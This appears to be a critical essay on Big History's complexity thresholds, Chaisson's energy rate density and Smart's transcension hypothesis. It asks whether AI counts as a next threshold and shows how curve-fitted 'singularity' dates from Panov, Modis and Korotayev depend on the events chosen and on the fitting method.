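# Is AI the next step in cosmic complexity? Big History thresholds, energy rate density and the transcension hypothesis

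## What the three schemes claim and the terms they use

Big History is the study of the past as one account running from the Big Bang to the present, including the formation of stars, the origin of life and the growth of industry. Big historians see these events as part of a growth in complexity, in which simple things have given rise to more complicated ones over 13.8 billion years, in a few places at least. If stars led to planets, planets to life and life to people, something may come after people, and artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate.

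Historian David Christian, astrophysicist Eric Chaisson and futurist John Smart have each worked out an account of rising cosmic complexity in enough detail to examine. Only Smart names AI as the next step, although a common summary attributes that view to all three. Christian's next step is a planet under conscious human management. Chaisson expects some system more complex than humanity to appear eventually but declines to forecast what it will be. In Smart's version, AI moves inward rather than out among the stars, into ever smaller and denser computers, until nobody outside can see it.

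### The three schemes in brief

Christian taught one of the first Big History courses, at Macquarie University in Sydney, and set out his version in the book *Maps of Time* (2004). He divides the past at eight thresholds, points at which something new and more complex appeared because the right ingredients met the right conditions. In his account, collective learning, the ability to share knowledge and build it up over generations, separates humans from other species. In *The Ninth Threshold*, an essay for students, he argues that collective learning has given one species power over a whole planet, and that the next threshold is therefore "a conscious planet", where human decisions, and no longer only geology and chemistry, determine some of the largest changes. He does not mention AI in the essay.

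Chaisson's main book is *Cosmic Evolution* (2001), which is also his name for the field. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he calls Big History compelling but provincial because it follows the one path that led to humans, whereas he wants an account of galaxies, stars, planets and life in general. His central concept is energy rate density (Φm), the energy flowing through a system per unit time and unit mass. He finds that Φm is generally higher in the kinds of system that appeared later, and he proposes it as a measure of complexity.

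Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, describes himself as "skeptical of future forecasting", yet thinks new forms of complexity will inevitably emerge, "perhaps eventually supplanting humanity and its tools". Those tools include computers, so AI as people now build it may also be supplanted. He discusses smart machines at length and thinks they will challenge humans for the lead in complexity, though the two might coexist or enter some kind of symbiosis. But he treats the technological singularity, a proposed point at which machine-driven change outruns human prediction or control, as one milestone among many.

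Smart has worked on his scheme since about 2000. In *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), he compares the universe to a living thing that both evolves and develops. In his view, most of what happens in it is unpredictable, like the course of evolution, while a few outcomes are very likely from the start, like the growth of a heart in an embryo. He calls the combination evolutionary development and counts the rise of "postbiological" (technological) intelligence among the likely outcomes. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), his main text on where that intelligence goes, claims that all sufficiently advanced civilizations turn inward to ever denser computing and end in black-hole-like conditions, which would help to explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. In a later essay, *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), he adds that civilizations in that state might be able to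 meet and compare what each has learned. In 2009 he called his framework "speculative philosophy and systems theory" and distinguished it from evo-devo, the established branch of biology from which he borrows the name.

The idea that the universe is evolving towards a goal is older than these books. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, called that goal the Omega Point. The Library of Consciousness, an online archive, defines it as a spiritual concept, the greatest complexity and consciousness towards which the universe is evolving. A related secular idea is the "epic of evolution", the biologist E. O. Wilson's phrase for the scientific history of the world told as a story people can live by. Chaisson accepts the phrase as another name for his own subject, but he rejects any goal and finds no purpose, plan or design in his data. Smart does argue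 for a goal, though from biology rather than from faith as Teilhard did.

### Energy, entropy and why order can grow

All three authors have to square their story with the second law of thermodynamics, which people often paraphrase as "everything runs down".

Energy is the ability to do work, such as lifting a weight, charging a battery or assembling a protein. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. A hot stone in a cold room has some, because the heat flowing out of it could drive a small engine. Once the stone and the air reach the same temperature, the energy is still in the room but can no longer drive the engine.

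Entropy measures how far that levelling has gone. Physicists define it as S = k ln W, where k is a constant of nature and W is the number of ways to arrange a system's atoms and their energies without changing anything an observer could measure from outside. Levelled-out states have enormously more arrangements than uneven ones, so a system left to itself drifts into them and does not drift back. This is why the second law of thermodynamics holds that the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not fall.

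Stars, cells and people are open systems. Energy passes through them, and the second law applies to the system and its surroundings taken together:

ΔS(system) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0

The first term can be negative as long as the second is positive and at least as large in magnitude. Chaisson describes the result as islands of order in a sea of growing disorder. For the human body, Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, takes an average diet of about 2,800 kilocalories a day, or roughly 136 watts, nearly all of which leaves the body as heat. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which in a room at 293 kelvin (20 °C) is about 0.46 joules per kelvin every second. Leaving aside the entropy of the food and waste, the body can mend tissue and keep its structure as long as its own entropy falls no faster than that. A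 single cell does the same on a smaller scale when it breaks down sugar to build proteins. The process doesn't require chemistry. When a cloud of gas contracts into a star, the entropy of the gas falls, but the light that the star emits into cold space carries away more than enough entropy to make up the difference.

The second law permits local order but does not produce it. Sunlight falls on bare rock as well as on leaves, and the rock does not come to life. Chaisson grants this when he writes that thermodynamics "specifies what can happen not what necessarily will happen". The second law alone therefore cannot explain why complexity rose.

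Order, in the sense of low entropy, is different from complexity, and the second law of thermodynamics is about entropy. Christian therefore overstates the conflict when he tells students that, by the laws of physics, the universe should be getting less and less complex, and presents the actual rise as a puzzle. A perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy, and a gas spread evenly through a box has as much as it can have, yet both are very simple. Cream poured into coffee starts as a plain layer on top and ends as a uniform beige mixture, with intricate swirls forming in between. The universe could likewise start and end simple, with complexity rising and then falling along the way, without breaking the second law. This resolves the puzzle, but it also means that thermodynamics alone cannot show that complexity will keep rising.

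### Complexity has no agreed measure

The schemes' claims about rising complexity depend on what complexity means, and the relevant fields have no agreed definition. Chaisson's working definition begins with the intricacy and variety among a system's interacting parts. He proposes measuring this by either the information needed to describe the system or the rate of energy flow through a given mass of it. These two measures may not agree.

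Different measures of complexity often rank the same things differently. The lungfish genome has about 133 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA, against 3.2 billion for a human, so by that measure of information a lungfish is some forty times as complex as a human. Energy rate density gives the opposite ranking, since Chaisson's figures for fish are lower than those for mammals. Counting genes instead of base pairs still puts humans below some plants. Chaisson gives humans about 22,300 genes, a banana about 37,000 and an apple about 57,000. Description length in general is also a poor measure of complexity. The molecules in a warm gas are arranged randomly, so a complete description of their arrangement is extremely long, but hardly anyone would call the gas complex for that reason.

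Chaisson concludes that information-based measures fail and that energy works better. Energy is certainly easier to measure, but his argument for this particular energy measure relies on a ranking he already had in mind. He rejects total energy because a star has far more of it than a flower, and he holds that any living thing is "surely" more complicated than any lifeless one. So he divides by mass, which puts life at the top. He chose the measure partly because it ranks life above stars, so he cannot count that ranking as a discovery.

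Chaisson does the opposite with galaxies. He once wrote that the Milky Way was as complex as the life in a tide pool or a tropical forest. But galaxies have a lower Φm than most stars, largely because they contain so much dark matter, which adds mass and gives off no light. Chaisson now accepts the ranking by Φm and dismisses his earlier view as a subjective impression. Perhaps he is right about galaxies, but he gives no rule for when intuition should override the measure, as it did in the previous case, and when it should not.

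Christian and Smart avoid this trouble by not measuring complexity. Christian writes about "more-complex and more-interesting things", which is clear enough for a narrative but too vague to test. Smart includes accelerating advances in complexity among the trends he wants to explain, "however we define such advances". This leaves a lot open, because the same trend can accelerate under one definition and stay flat under another.

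### Four kinds of claim

The three authors describe the past, report measured trends, propose laws or mechanisms, and make forecasts. Evidence for one kind of claim may do little to support another, so it helps to keep them separate.

Dated rocks, fossils and starlight support the claim that stars formed before the Earth and single cells before animals, and the order of the main events is not in dispute. Choosing eight turning points is a further step. For such a list to reveal something about the universe, and not just about its author, the author would need a rule for what counts as a threshold, fixed in advance, that leads other people to much the same list. Christian does not claim to have one. He says that he could have looked at many more thresholds, and that these eight are among the most important and interesting, at least to a human being living on Earth.

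Establishing a measured trend requires defining a quantity before seeing the results, measuring it the same way in every system, and choosing the systems without regard to how they will score. Chaisson has a defined quantity, unlike Christian or Smart, but his choice of systems is the weak point. He notes that his best-known graph plots systems on the path that led to humankind: the Milky Way, the Sun, the Earth and life on it. Anyone who starts from the most complex thing they know and traces its history backwards will probably get a rising line, whatever has happened in the rest of the universe. The graph may be accurate and still provide little evidence about matter in general, most of which has never become part of anything alive.

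Claims about a law or mechanism are more ambitious, because they are meant to explain why the trend exists. In an essay for *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, Chaisson described his aim as finding "a physical law that conceives, orders, and maintains all structure in the Universe", and admitted that this might sound arrogant. He has more recently proposed a kind of selection, in which each system has a suitable range of energy flow and disappears if it gets too little or too much. This could be true and important, but to test it, a researcher would have to work out the right range for a system before knowing whether the system survived. If survival itself is the evidence that the energy flow was right, the proposal would fit any outcome, so it wouldn't explain why some systems survive and others don't. Smart's mechanism, development, is hard to test for a different reason. Biologists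 know that embryos develop predictably because they have watched many of them, but we can observe only one universe.

AI enters the discussion through forecasts. The futurist Voros, in *Profiling ‘Threshold 9’*, uses Christian's eight thresholds, which sort the past, as a framework for thinking about the coming global future. This can be useful, but a list of past thresholds does not show what the next one will be, and even a well-measured trend can stop. Chaisson himself observes that energy rate density in many systems rises steeply for a while and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, and he thinks engines and aircraft may already be levelling off. A forecaster who extends a trend needs some reason to believe that whatever drove it will keep operating.

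A forecast should also be testable. Chaisson expects something more complex to appear but doesn't say when or what it will be, so his forecast can't be refuted and isn't much use for planning. Christian's is nearly as hard to refute, because he allows that people may manage the planet well or badly. Smart's is easier to refute. In *The transcension hypothesis*, he predicts that the radio and television signals leaking from young civilizations will stop, without exception, as each one reaches postbiological intelligence. Finding one such civilization still leaking signals long after that point would count against his hypothesis.

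## How Big History chooses its thresholds, and what it puts ninth

Christian's eight thresholds run from the Big Bang to the modern world. The table gives each threshold's approximate date and the part of the universe it covers.

| Threshold | What appeared | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The universe | 13.8 billion years ago | Everywhere |
| 2 | Stars | Within a few hundred million years of the Big Bang | Throughout the universe |
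| 3 | Heavy chemical elements | From the first large stars onwards | Throughout the universe |
| 4 | The Earth and solar system | 4.5 billion years ago | One star and its planets |
| 5 | Life on Earth | About 4 billion years ago | One planet |
| 6 | *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 to 300,000 years ago | One species |
| 7 | Agriculture | About 11,000 years ago | One species |
| 8 | The Modern Revolution | The last two or three centuries | One species |

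Big historians call the right conditions for a threshold "Goldilocks conditions". Christian took that idea from Fred Spier, who taught Big History at the University of Amsterdam and now thinks the field should give up thresholds.

### The test applied to stars and to farming

Christian's test of ingredients, conditions and novelty works best for the heavy elements. The ingredients are hydrogen and helium, almost the only elements the Big Bang produced. To make anything heavier, atomic nuclei have to fuse, but they are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only at very high temperatures, where they collide fast enough. Hydrogen fuses into helium at around 10 million kelvin and helium into carbon at around 100 million. Heavier fuels need even higher temperatures. Beyond iron, fusion absorbs energy instead of releasing it, and most of the heavier elements form when nuclei capture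 neutrons, for instance in ageing stars or when two neutron stars collide.

The temperature of a star's core depends mainly on the star's mass, so physicists can predict roughly which elements it will make. The Sun will make nothing heavier than carbon and oxygen, while a star well over ten times as massive can make elements up to iron. The result is certainly new, since without these elements there would be no rock, no water and hardly any chemistry. Even Spier (2022), in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History*, accepts that "threshold" is a good word here, because the process requires clearly defined temperatures and pressures.

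Agriculture is much harder to predict. Christian gives three Goldilocks conditions for it: new technologies, growing population pressure and the warmer climate that followed the last ice age. But nobody can say how much population pressure farming requires, or how warm the climate has to be. The whole planet warmed, yet people in different regions took up farming thousands of years apart, and in some places they never did. An earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago, passed without any known farming, although *Homo sapiens* already existed. People then may have known too little or been too few, but the only sign that a condition was missing is that farming did not appear, whereas a physicist can measure a star's mass before making a prediction.

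The historian Ian Hesketh raises a different objection in an essay that Bunk reprinted in part as *What Big History Overlooks In Its Myth*. He finds Christian's three conditions too deterministic, because they make farming look almost unavoidable and give the farmers very little part in bringing it about. The actual change was slow and often violent, some people resisted it, and its course depended on who had power over whom. I think Hesketh is right about the course of events, but people in several regions took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age, so the climate probably mattered.

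The origin of life has the same problem as agriculture, because scientists only partly understand its causes and chance may have played a large role. The problem is worse for the Big Bang, the first entry on the list. Spier points out that nobody knows of any circumstances that allowed it to happen or held it back, so it has no known ingredients or conditions.

### From an audio course to a school course

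The thresholds are newer than Big History. Christian introduced the term "big history" in a 1991 article, but according to Spier the thresholds do not appear even in *Maps of Time* (2004). Christian added them for an audio version of the book, which the lecture publisher The Great Courses released in about 2008. Bill Gates listened to it and decided to fund an online course for secondary schools, the Big History Project. Christian launched the project in March 2011 with a TED talk built around the eight thresholds, in which he said that "we" in Big History call these moments thresholds.

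Spier replies that hardly anyone else in the field did. He had worked closely with Christian from 1995, when the Amsterdam course began, and had emailed his objections about six weeks before the talk. He says he got no answer and the project stopped consulting him. This is his side of the disagreement, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

The eighth threshold has also changed. In the TED talk it was the Modern Revolution. In Christian's book *Origin Story* (2018) it became the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which humans dominate change on the Earth's surface, though a timeline in the same book calls it the fossil fuel revolution. These two names refer to different events, since heavy use of fossil fuels began two or three centuries ago and *Origin Story* puts the start of the Anthropocene in the twentieth century. The gap is tiny beside 13.8 billion years, but it matters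 to anyone who fits a curve to the dates to find the next turning point. Readers will also expect the ninth threshold to involve a new source of energy if they think the eighth was about fuel, or a change in how people use their power over the planet if they think it was about that power.

### Spier's case for dropping the thresholds

Spier's main complaint is that Christian has never said what makes a rise in complexity large enough to count as a threshold. His list has no entry for the nearly four billion years between the first life and the first humans, when living things began to capture sunlight, developed complex bodies and moved onto land. Within human history, it leaves out tool use, the control of fire and the contact between continents that followed Columbus's voyage. Christian has called the rise of states a "mini threshold", but without a rule for full thresholds, it is hard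 to tell why it doesn't qualify as one.

Spier also asks why computer networks are not on the list. Their omission makes the list harder to apply to AI. If computer networks are too small a change to count, it is unclear how much larger a change AI would have to bring. If they are large enough, AI may be only a later stage of a threshold that people crossed decades ago.

He also objects that the scheme changes its subject. Stars and heavy elements appeared all over the universe, but from the fourth threshold onwards the scheme covers one solar system, then one planet, then one species. Many other stars must have formed planets, often long before the Sun did, and there may be forms of complexity elsewhere that nobody has detected or imagined. It is reasonable to write a history of the Earth, but a mistake to treat what happened here as the direction in which the universe is going.

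Spier then writes that human history, even if it began seven million years ago, takes up only about 0.05 percent of the time since the Big Bang but contains four of the eight thresholds. His own list has only three in that period: humans, agriculture and the modern world. The count reaches four only if you include the ninth, which is still in the future. Three out of eight is still a lot for so short a time. Change may have been speeding up, or people may know and care more about recent events. We can't tell which from a list that one historian put together by judgement.

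Finally, every threshold is a rise in complexity, but complexity also falls. Spier suggests "collective forgetting" as a counterpart to Christian's collective learning. His main present-day example is the biosphere, which humans have been simplifying for about 12,000 years. This objection seriously weakens any forecast based on the thresholds, because a list that leaves out losses can't show how common they are and will always make another rise look like the natural next step.

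### Does "it teaches well" rescue a forecast?

Spier says that when he put these points to supporters of the thresholds in private, they usually agreed that the choice was arbitrary but said it had proved good for teaching. Gregg Henriques and Tyler Volk, who want to replace the scheme, similarly call the thresholds "mostly educational anchor points" in a 2023 issue of the Journal of Big History.

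This seems to me a reasonable defence of a school course. A teacher who covers fourteen billion years in one year has to divide them up somehow, and people don't expect such divisions to be laws of nature.

Christian's list of thresholds doesn't help forecast the next one. In *Dual Closure*, Jagers op Akkerhuis explains why with two made-up sequences. The first is I, II, III, which most people would continue with IIII. The second includes a star symbol, happiness, a picture of a stone and the colour green, and its only rule is that each item is something a person could think of. Both sequences follow their rules, but only the first suggests what comes next. Christian chose his thresholds partly because they interest human beings, so the list implies little more about the next entry than that it will interest human beings too.

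The earlier thresholds also don't predict the later ones. A reader who knew only the first five would have no reason to expect a primate with language, and a reader in 1600 who knew the first seven could not have predicted coal and steam power from them.

### Three versions of Threshold 9

Christian, Voros and the historian Elise Bohan all start from the threshold scheme, and they come up with three different ninth thresholds.

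Christian's ninth threshold is the conscious planet. In his usual test, the ingredient is a planet with a species powerful enough to change it deliberately, and the Goldilocks condition is that members of the species can work together on a planetary scale. In *Origin Story* he lists the ninth threshold as a sustainable world order, with a question mark. The two descriptions fit together reasonably well, since people could hardly manage a planet for long without such an order.

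Machines play a small part in Christian's more recent thinking. In 2023, a year after his book *Future Stories*, he described three possible futures. In the first, civilisation collapses because people fail to control technologies they invented. In the second, growth slows, people learn to live within the planet's limits and the conscious planet arrives. In the third, which follows from the second, humans and their descendants spread to other worlds. Christian doubts that the stable period would last more than a millennium or two, because people are already learning to alter their genes and bodies. Their successors might be creatures much like us, very capable machines, or a combination of the two.

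In Christian's account, AI is one possible successor to humanity, but it isn't the ninth threshold. He doesn't say what would happen if machines began making the large decisions about the planet before people had learned to make them together. His definition of a "conscious" planet refers to human decisions, so a planet that AI managed well might never meet it.

Voros defines Threshold 9 as the time when fossil fuels are no longer the main source of energy for human societies. Fossil fuels are finite, so their dominance has to end, and this definition lets him ask what the world might look like from then on without arguing about when oil will run short. He sorts the possibilities with a scheme from fellow futurist James Dator, which groups all images of the future into continued growth, collapse, a society disciplined by some set of values or limits, and transformation. Barring a catastrophe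 or a breakthrough in energy, Voros thinks the most probable outcome is a slow descent, over decades to centuries, into a society with less energy and probably less complexity.

Voros also draws an analogy with the seventh threshold. People have been foraging for fossil fuels, moving on when a deposit runs out, much as hunter-gatherers foraged for food. Now they may have to become "energy farmers", who harvest sunlight, wind and underground heat where they find them. If so, population and wealth might shift towards places with good supplies, as they once shifted towards good farmland. He calls this a way of generating ideas and doesn't assume that history will repeat itself.

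The end of fossil fuel dominance is easy to check, unlike the emergence of a conscious planet. The descent is much less certain. Voros expects it because renewable sources are less concentrated than coal and oil, but solar power has become far cheaper since he wrote, and a diffuse source can still be abundant. Christian also defines thresholds as increases in complexity, so if Voros is right about the descent, his Threshold 9 is not a threshold in Christian's sense. It is more like the downward crossing that Spier says the scheme leaves out.

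Bohan (2020) comes closest to putting AI next. In *Threshold 9*, she expects the next hundred years to bring a "transhuman era" in which society, technology and the planet change ever faster and humans and machines converge. She relies on two ideas, the Great Acceleration and the Law of Accelerating Returns. The first is the steep rise, since about 1950, in population, energy use and human effects on the environment. The second is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology advances ever faster because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Bohan says her case does not need a technological singularity, here meaning a sudden break brought on by machine intelligence, because there will be enough disruption without one. This makes her forecast more modest than Kurzweil's, but it also makes it hard to say when we would have crossed the threshold, because an era of fast change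 has no obvious start.

Christian, Voros and Bohan list nearly the same eight thresholds, so the list contributes very little to what they put ninth. They disagree about the ninth largely because they disagree about what was important in the eighth. For Christian it was human power over the planet, for Voros it was fossil fuel, and for Bohan it was the speed of change. Christian and Bohan carry that feature forward into the ninth threshold, while Voros takes it away.

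### Would AI count under an explicit rule?

Several researchers have tried to supply the rule that Christian lacks. *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history* (Aunger, 2007) ties the major transitions to stepwise increases in the energy flow that systems can manage. Volk counts a new level whenever existing things combine into a new kind of thing, which gives him twelve levels, from fundamental particles to states. By that rule, I'd guess the thirteenth level would be some union of states, which is closer to Christian's world order than to AI.

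Gerard Jagers op Akkerhuis, an ecologist at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, has a stricter rule, and it does point towards AI. Under this rule, which he calls dual closure, a new level appears when things form a new kind of cycle, repeatedly changing one another's states, and a new kind of boundary encloses the cycle. In a cell, a membrane encloses a set of molecules that help to make one another. In an atom, protons and neutrons bind into a nucleus by exchanging particles called pions, and a shell of electrons surrounds the nucleus. Repeating the step gives a ladder from protons and neutrons through atoms, molecules, bacteria, complex cells and plants to animals with brains. In a brain, the cycle is the signals passing between groups of neurons, and the boundary is the senses and muscles that connect the brain to the world.

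The rule removes most of Christian's list. Stars, planets and societies don't qualify, because they are collections of interacting things with no dual closure of their own. Heavy atoms are on the same level as light ones, and humans on the same level as horses, so neither qualifies as a new step. As far as I can tell, the origin of life is the only one of the eight thresholds that clearly qualifies. A conscious planet would not qualify either, since it is a kind of society.

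Jagers op Akkerhuis presents his rule partly as an answer to Spier. It defines a threshold exactly and allows systems to lose levels as well as gain them, though he doesn't claim that it organises the whole of Big History. He also uses it to make predictions. In his doctoral thesis, *The Operator Hierarchy* (2010), he argues that the next important step is a brain that can read and copy its own structure, including everything it has learned. No animal can do this, so parents pass on genes and then have to spend years teaching their children. To copy itself, a brain would need to know every connection between its neurons and the strength of each one, and he thinks only a machine could realistically have that information.

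To apply this rule to a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, we first need to look for a cycle. In the standard design, information passes through the network's layers in one direction as the model works out each word. There is a loop of sorts when the model writes, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. But Jagers op Akkerhuis describes groups of neurons that learn and change one another directly, whereas a language model's loop runs through the whole network and out into the text, and its connection strengths usually stay fixed during use. On a strict reading, then, there is no closure, though a looser reading could allow it.

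The boundary of an individual AI is also unclear, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once on shared computers. AI systems do have something like senses and muscles, since a chatbot takes in and produces text and a robot has cameras and motors.

Even a machine that met both requirements would only reach the level of a horse, because the thesis puts the simplest artificial brains in the same class as animal ones. To go higher, it would have to copy itself. A model's connection strengths are numbers in a file, and an engineer can duplicate them exactly, with all that the model has learned. But the thesis requires the system itself to have this access to its network, and in ordinary use the developer controls the files. So current AI has much of what the next level requires, though it may not yet meet the requirements of the level below. I think that it doesn't count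 as a new level, but that engineers could build a system that does by adding internal feedback, a clearer boundary and access to its own files.

That answer is more definite than any Christian's scheme can give, but it is only as reliable as the rule, which has some awkward exceptions. Under the rule, each level should grow out of the one just below it. However, the atom's outer shell consists of electrons, which come from further down the ladder, and brains developed inside animals' bodies rather than forming from whole plants or fungi joining together. Jagers op Akkerhuis explains both cases, but his explanations make it look as if he adjusted the rule to fit a ladder he already had in mind.

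To his credit, he says that an intelligence that could improve itself without these loops would refute his theory. If one-directional networks can do that, the right conclusion may be that dual closure is a bad test, rather than that AI has failed it. He also doesn't claim that the next level must come. People would have to build it, and if they decided not to, that line of development on Earth would stop.

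### Hesketh's historical critique

Hesketh's wider criticism is of Big History as a kind of writing. In *The Story of Big History*, Hesketh (2014) describes a group of historians who claim to offer a scientific account of everything but hold it together with an elegant story. In *A History of Big History*, Hesketh (2023) compares it with earlier attempts to join human and natural history, including universal histories and evolutionary epics. Compared with these, the thresholds look more like the latest example of an old genre than a discovery of the past few decades.

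Big History's dates for the Big Bang and the first stars are far better than anything a Victorian had. But writers in this old genre have often made the whole past lead up to the concerns of their own time, and the ninth thresholds show some of the same habit. Voros wrote during a debate about "peak oil", the point at which oil production would start to fall, and made the ninth threshold about energy. Christian worries about the climate and nuclear weapons, and made it about managing the planet. A Big Historian writing now would very likely choose AI. That wouldn't make the choice wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence other than the list.

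I think Hesketh's best point is that Big History treats people inconsistently. According to the essay that Bunk reprints, it presents humans in the past largely as passive vehicles for flows of energy, with each threshold arriving when the conditions are right, but then gives readers a responsibility to shape the future. These two views are hard to reconcile, because readers have little to decide if conditions bring thresholds about. If decisions matter as much as Christian hopes, they probably mattered in the past too, and a list of conditions leaves out much of the explanation.

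Lisa Sideris, a scholar of religion and the environment, raises a related difficulty in GTI Forum's *Big History and Great Transition*, part of a discussion of Christian's ideas. Christian trusts human creativity to find a way out of the present crisis. Sideris asks how a story about humans rising to dominance can guide people out of a crisis that seems to come from their urge to dominate.

### What a list made in hindsight can predict

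The list also includes only successes, a limitation that would remain even if everyone agreed on a rule for choosing thresholds. To estimate how likely a new threshold is when the ingredients and conditions seem to be in place, we would need to know how often they were in place and nothing happened, which nobody knows. There may be millions of planets where life could have started and didn't, or there may be none. On Earth, we have no record of which species nearly developed language.

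A list of eight thresholds that omits the failures can't be used to estimate the probability of a ninth, let alone its date or nature. It is still useful for choosing questions to ask about a candidate. For AI, the ingredients are fairly clear: chips, data, electricity and training methods. The conditions are much less clear, because nobody has a value for AI, like the core temperature at which helium turns into carbon in a star, that could be measured beforehand and used to predict that a new kind of thing will appear. If researchers ever find one, it will come from studying AI systems, just as the prediction about stars came from nuclear physics and not from the other entries on Christian's list.

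## Do the turning points speed up toward a date?

Christian's eight thresholds are too few and too loosely chosen to extrapolate from. Other writers have compiled longer lists of major events and analyzed the dates. They find that the interval between successive events shrinks by a roughly constant factor, and they use this to calculate a date at which the intervals would reach zero.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gives a small example. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, counts about two centuries from the first mechanical calculator (1623) to Charles Babbage's plan for a programmable computer (the 1830s), one century from there to the first working programmable machines, and half a century more to the World Wide Web (1990). If each interval is half the one before, the next breakthrough was due 25 years later, in 2015, and the one after that in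 2027. The intervals from 1990 onwards add up like this:

25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 + … = 50

Each term covers half the remaining distance to 50, so the total gets arbitrarily close to 50 but never passes it. Every future breakthrough in the series therefore falls before 2040, the latest year in which Schmidhuber expected it to converge. In general, if the first interval is d and each later interval is the previous one divided by α, the total is dα/(α − 1), which is finite whenever α is greater than 1.

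Ten halvings after the 25-year interval, the breakthroughs would be nine days apart. No real process can keep accelerating like that. The shrinking intervals converge on a date that mathematicians call a singularity, which here means only the point where a formula gives an infinite answer. It does not imply that anything would happen then, such as machines escaping human control.

### Panov, Modis and Kurzweil

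Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, applied the idea to the whole history of life. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, lists 19 "biospheric revolutions", numbered from 0 (the origin of life, 4 billion years ago) to 18 (the information revolution, 1950). The others include the Cambrian explosion, the end of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the invention of farming. He fits them with

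tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where tₙ is the date of event n, T is the length of the whole period, α is the shrink factor and t* is the singularity. The best fit has α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. Panov admits that there is "no exact method" for choosing the events. He used another author's signs of a revolution for guidance and took the events of human history from two existing schemes. He also says that his formula is a description and not a theory, and that nobody should use it for serious predictions about the far future.

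In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, pooled 302 dates from 13 lists of turning points, most of them compiled by other people. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by a Nobel laureate in chemistry and one of Modis's own. He sorted the dates into time intervals that get longer further back, each sized to contain one cluster, and used the clusters to define 28 "canonical" milestones. The first is the Big Bang and the last, dated 1995, combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

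To turn dates into complexity, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumes that all milestones are equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by the gap before the next one. He never measures complexity separately, so "complexity is rising" just means that the gaps are shrinking. One odd result is that, on his most recent list, the Internet adds about 14,000 times as much complexity as the control of fire, only because the next milestone came after 28 years instead of 400,000.

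If that growth had continued at a constant rate per milestone, the gaps after 1995 would have been 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on. Modis calculated that people alive in 2026 would then have seen all the change that could ever happen. This was one reason he preferred a different curve.

Ray Kurzweil reprinted Modis's milestones, without the Big Bang, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as one of several charts showing that change is accelerating. But he based his well-known date of 2045 on projections of computing power and never calculated one from the milestones.

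### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history with mathematical models in Moscow, did that calculation in the Journal of Big History. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, although an exponential curve in time has no singularity. It gets steeper for ever but is finite on every date. The curve that fits is a hyperbola:

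y = C/(t* − t)

Here y is the number of major events per year at time t, and C is a constant close to 2. With C = 2, the formula gives one event per century in 1829, two hundred years before a singularity in 2029, and one per thousand years in AD 29. Each event arrives after half of the remaining time has passed, as in Schmidhuber's example, so the shrinking intervals and the hyperbola are two descriptions of the same pattern.

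Korotayev finds a singularity in 2029 for the Modis–Kurzweil list, with an R² of 0.9989, and in 2027 for Panov's list, with an R² of 0.9991. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and 1 would be a perfect fit. Korotayev republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). He kept the dates and the conclusion, and gave an R² of only 0.2755 for an exponential curve fitted to the Modis–Kurzweil list.

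Korotayev calculated a date of 2027 from almost the same events that Panov had used to get 2004, so the choice of fitting method alone can move the date by more than twenty years.

Korotayev adds a third curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that world population since AD 1 had also followed a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Korotayev thinks the close match between the three dates is largely a coincidence, but that the shared shape is not. More people means more inventors, and inventions let more people live. This is a plausible account of human history, but it can't explain why the same curve should fit the three or four billion years before there were any inventors.

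### Why Korotayev and Modis expect slower change

Korotayev does not expect an explosion of technology in the late 2020s, because he argues that the pace of major events will follow the same course as world population. Population stayed close to the hyperbola until the early 1970s, then fell further and further below it as birth rates dropped. When von Foerster's date passed last month, there were a little over 8 billion people on Earth. The formula correctly implied that the old pattern could not last, but the pattern broke about fifty years before that date. In Korotayev's view, the singularity marks roughly where acceleration gives way to slowing. He thinks the slowing has already begun, and cites economists who find weaker growth and innovation in recent decades.

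The population data are the best part of his case because they are estimates of a quantity, not somebody's choice of events. They show that acceleration in human history was real. But although the curve fit nearly two thousand years of data extremely well, it stopped fitting within about fifteen years of its publication.

Modis expects slowing for a different reason. He replaces the exponential with a logistic (S-shaped) curve for total complexity, like that of a population that grows freely at first and then runs into a limit. In his model, the complexity added by each milestone rises until total complexity is halfway to its limit, then falls. He argues that complexity leads to more complexity but that too much is harmful, much as a network with too many connections becomes hard to change. In 2002 the logistic curve fitted somewhat better than the exponential (confidence levels of 70 and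 30 percent), but not by enough to rule out the exponential. The logistic fit put the fastest change around 1990 and the next three milestones in about 2038, 2083 and 2152.

In more recent work, Modis leaves out the early universe and uses 14 milestones from fire to AI. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, drew them from 128 dates, including the dates of 25 events that ChatGPT suggested and he checked. He dates AI to 2023, places it near the top of the bell curve and expects the next comparable milestone between 2050 and 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the forecast and concludes that complexity may be at its historical peak.

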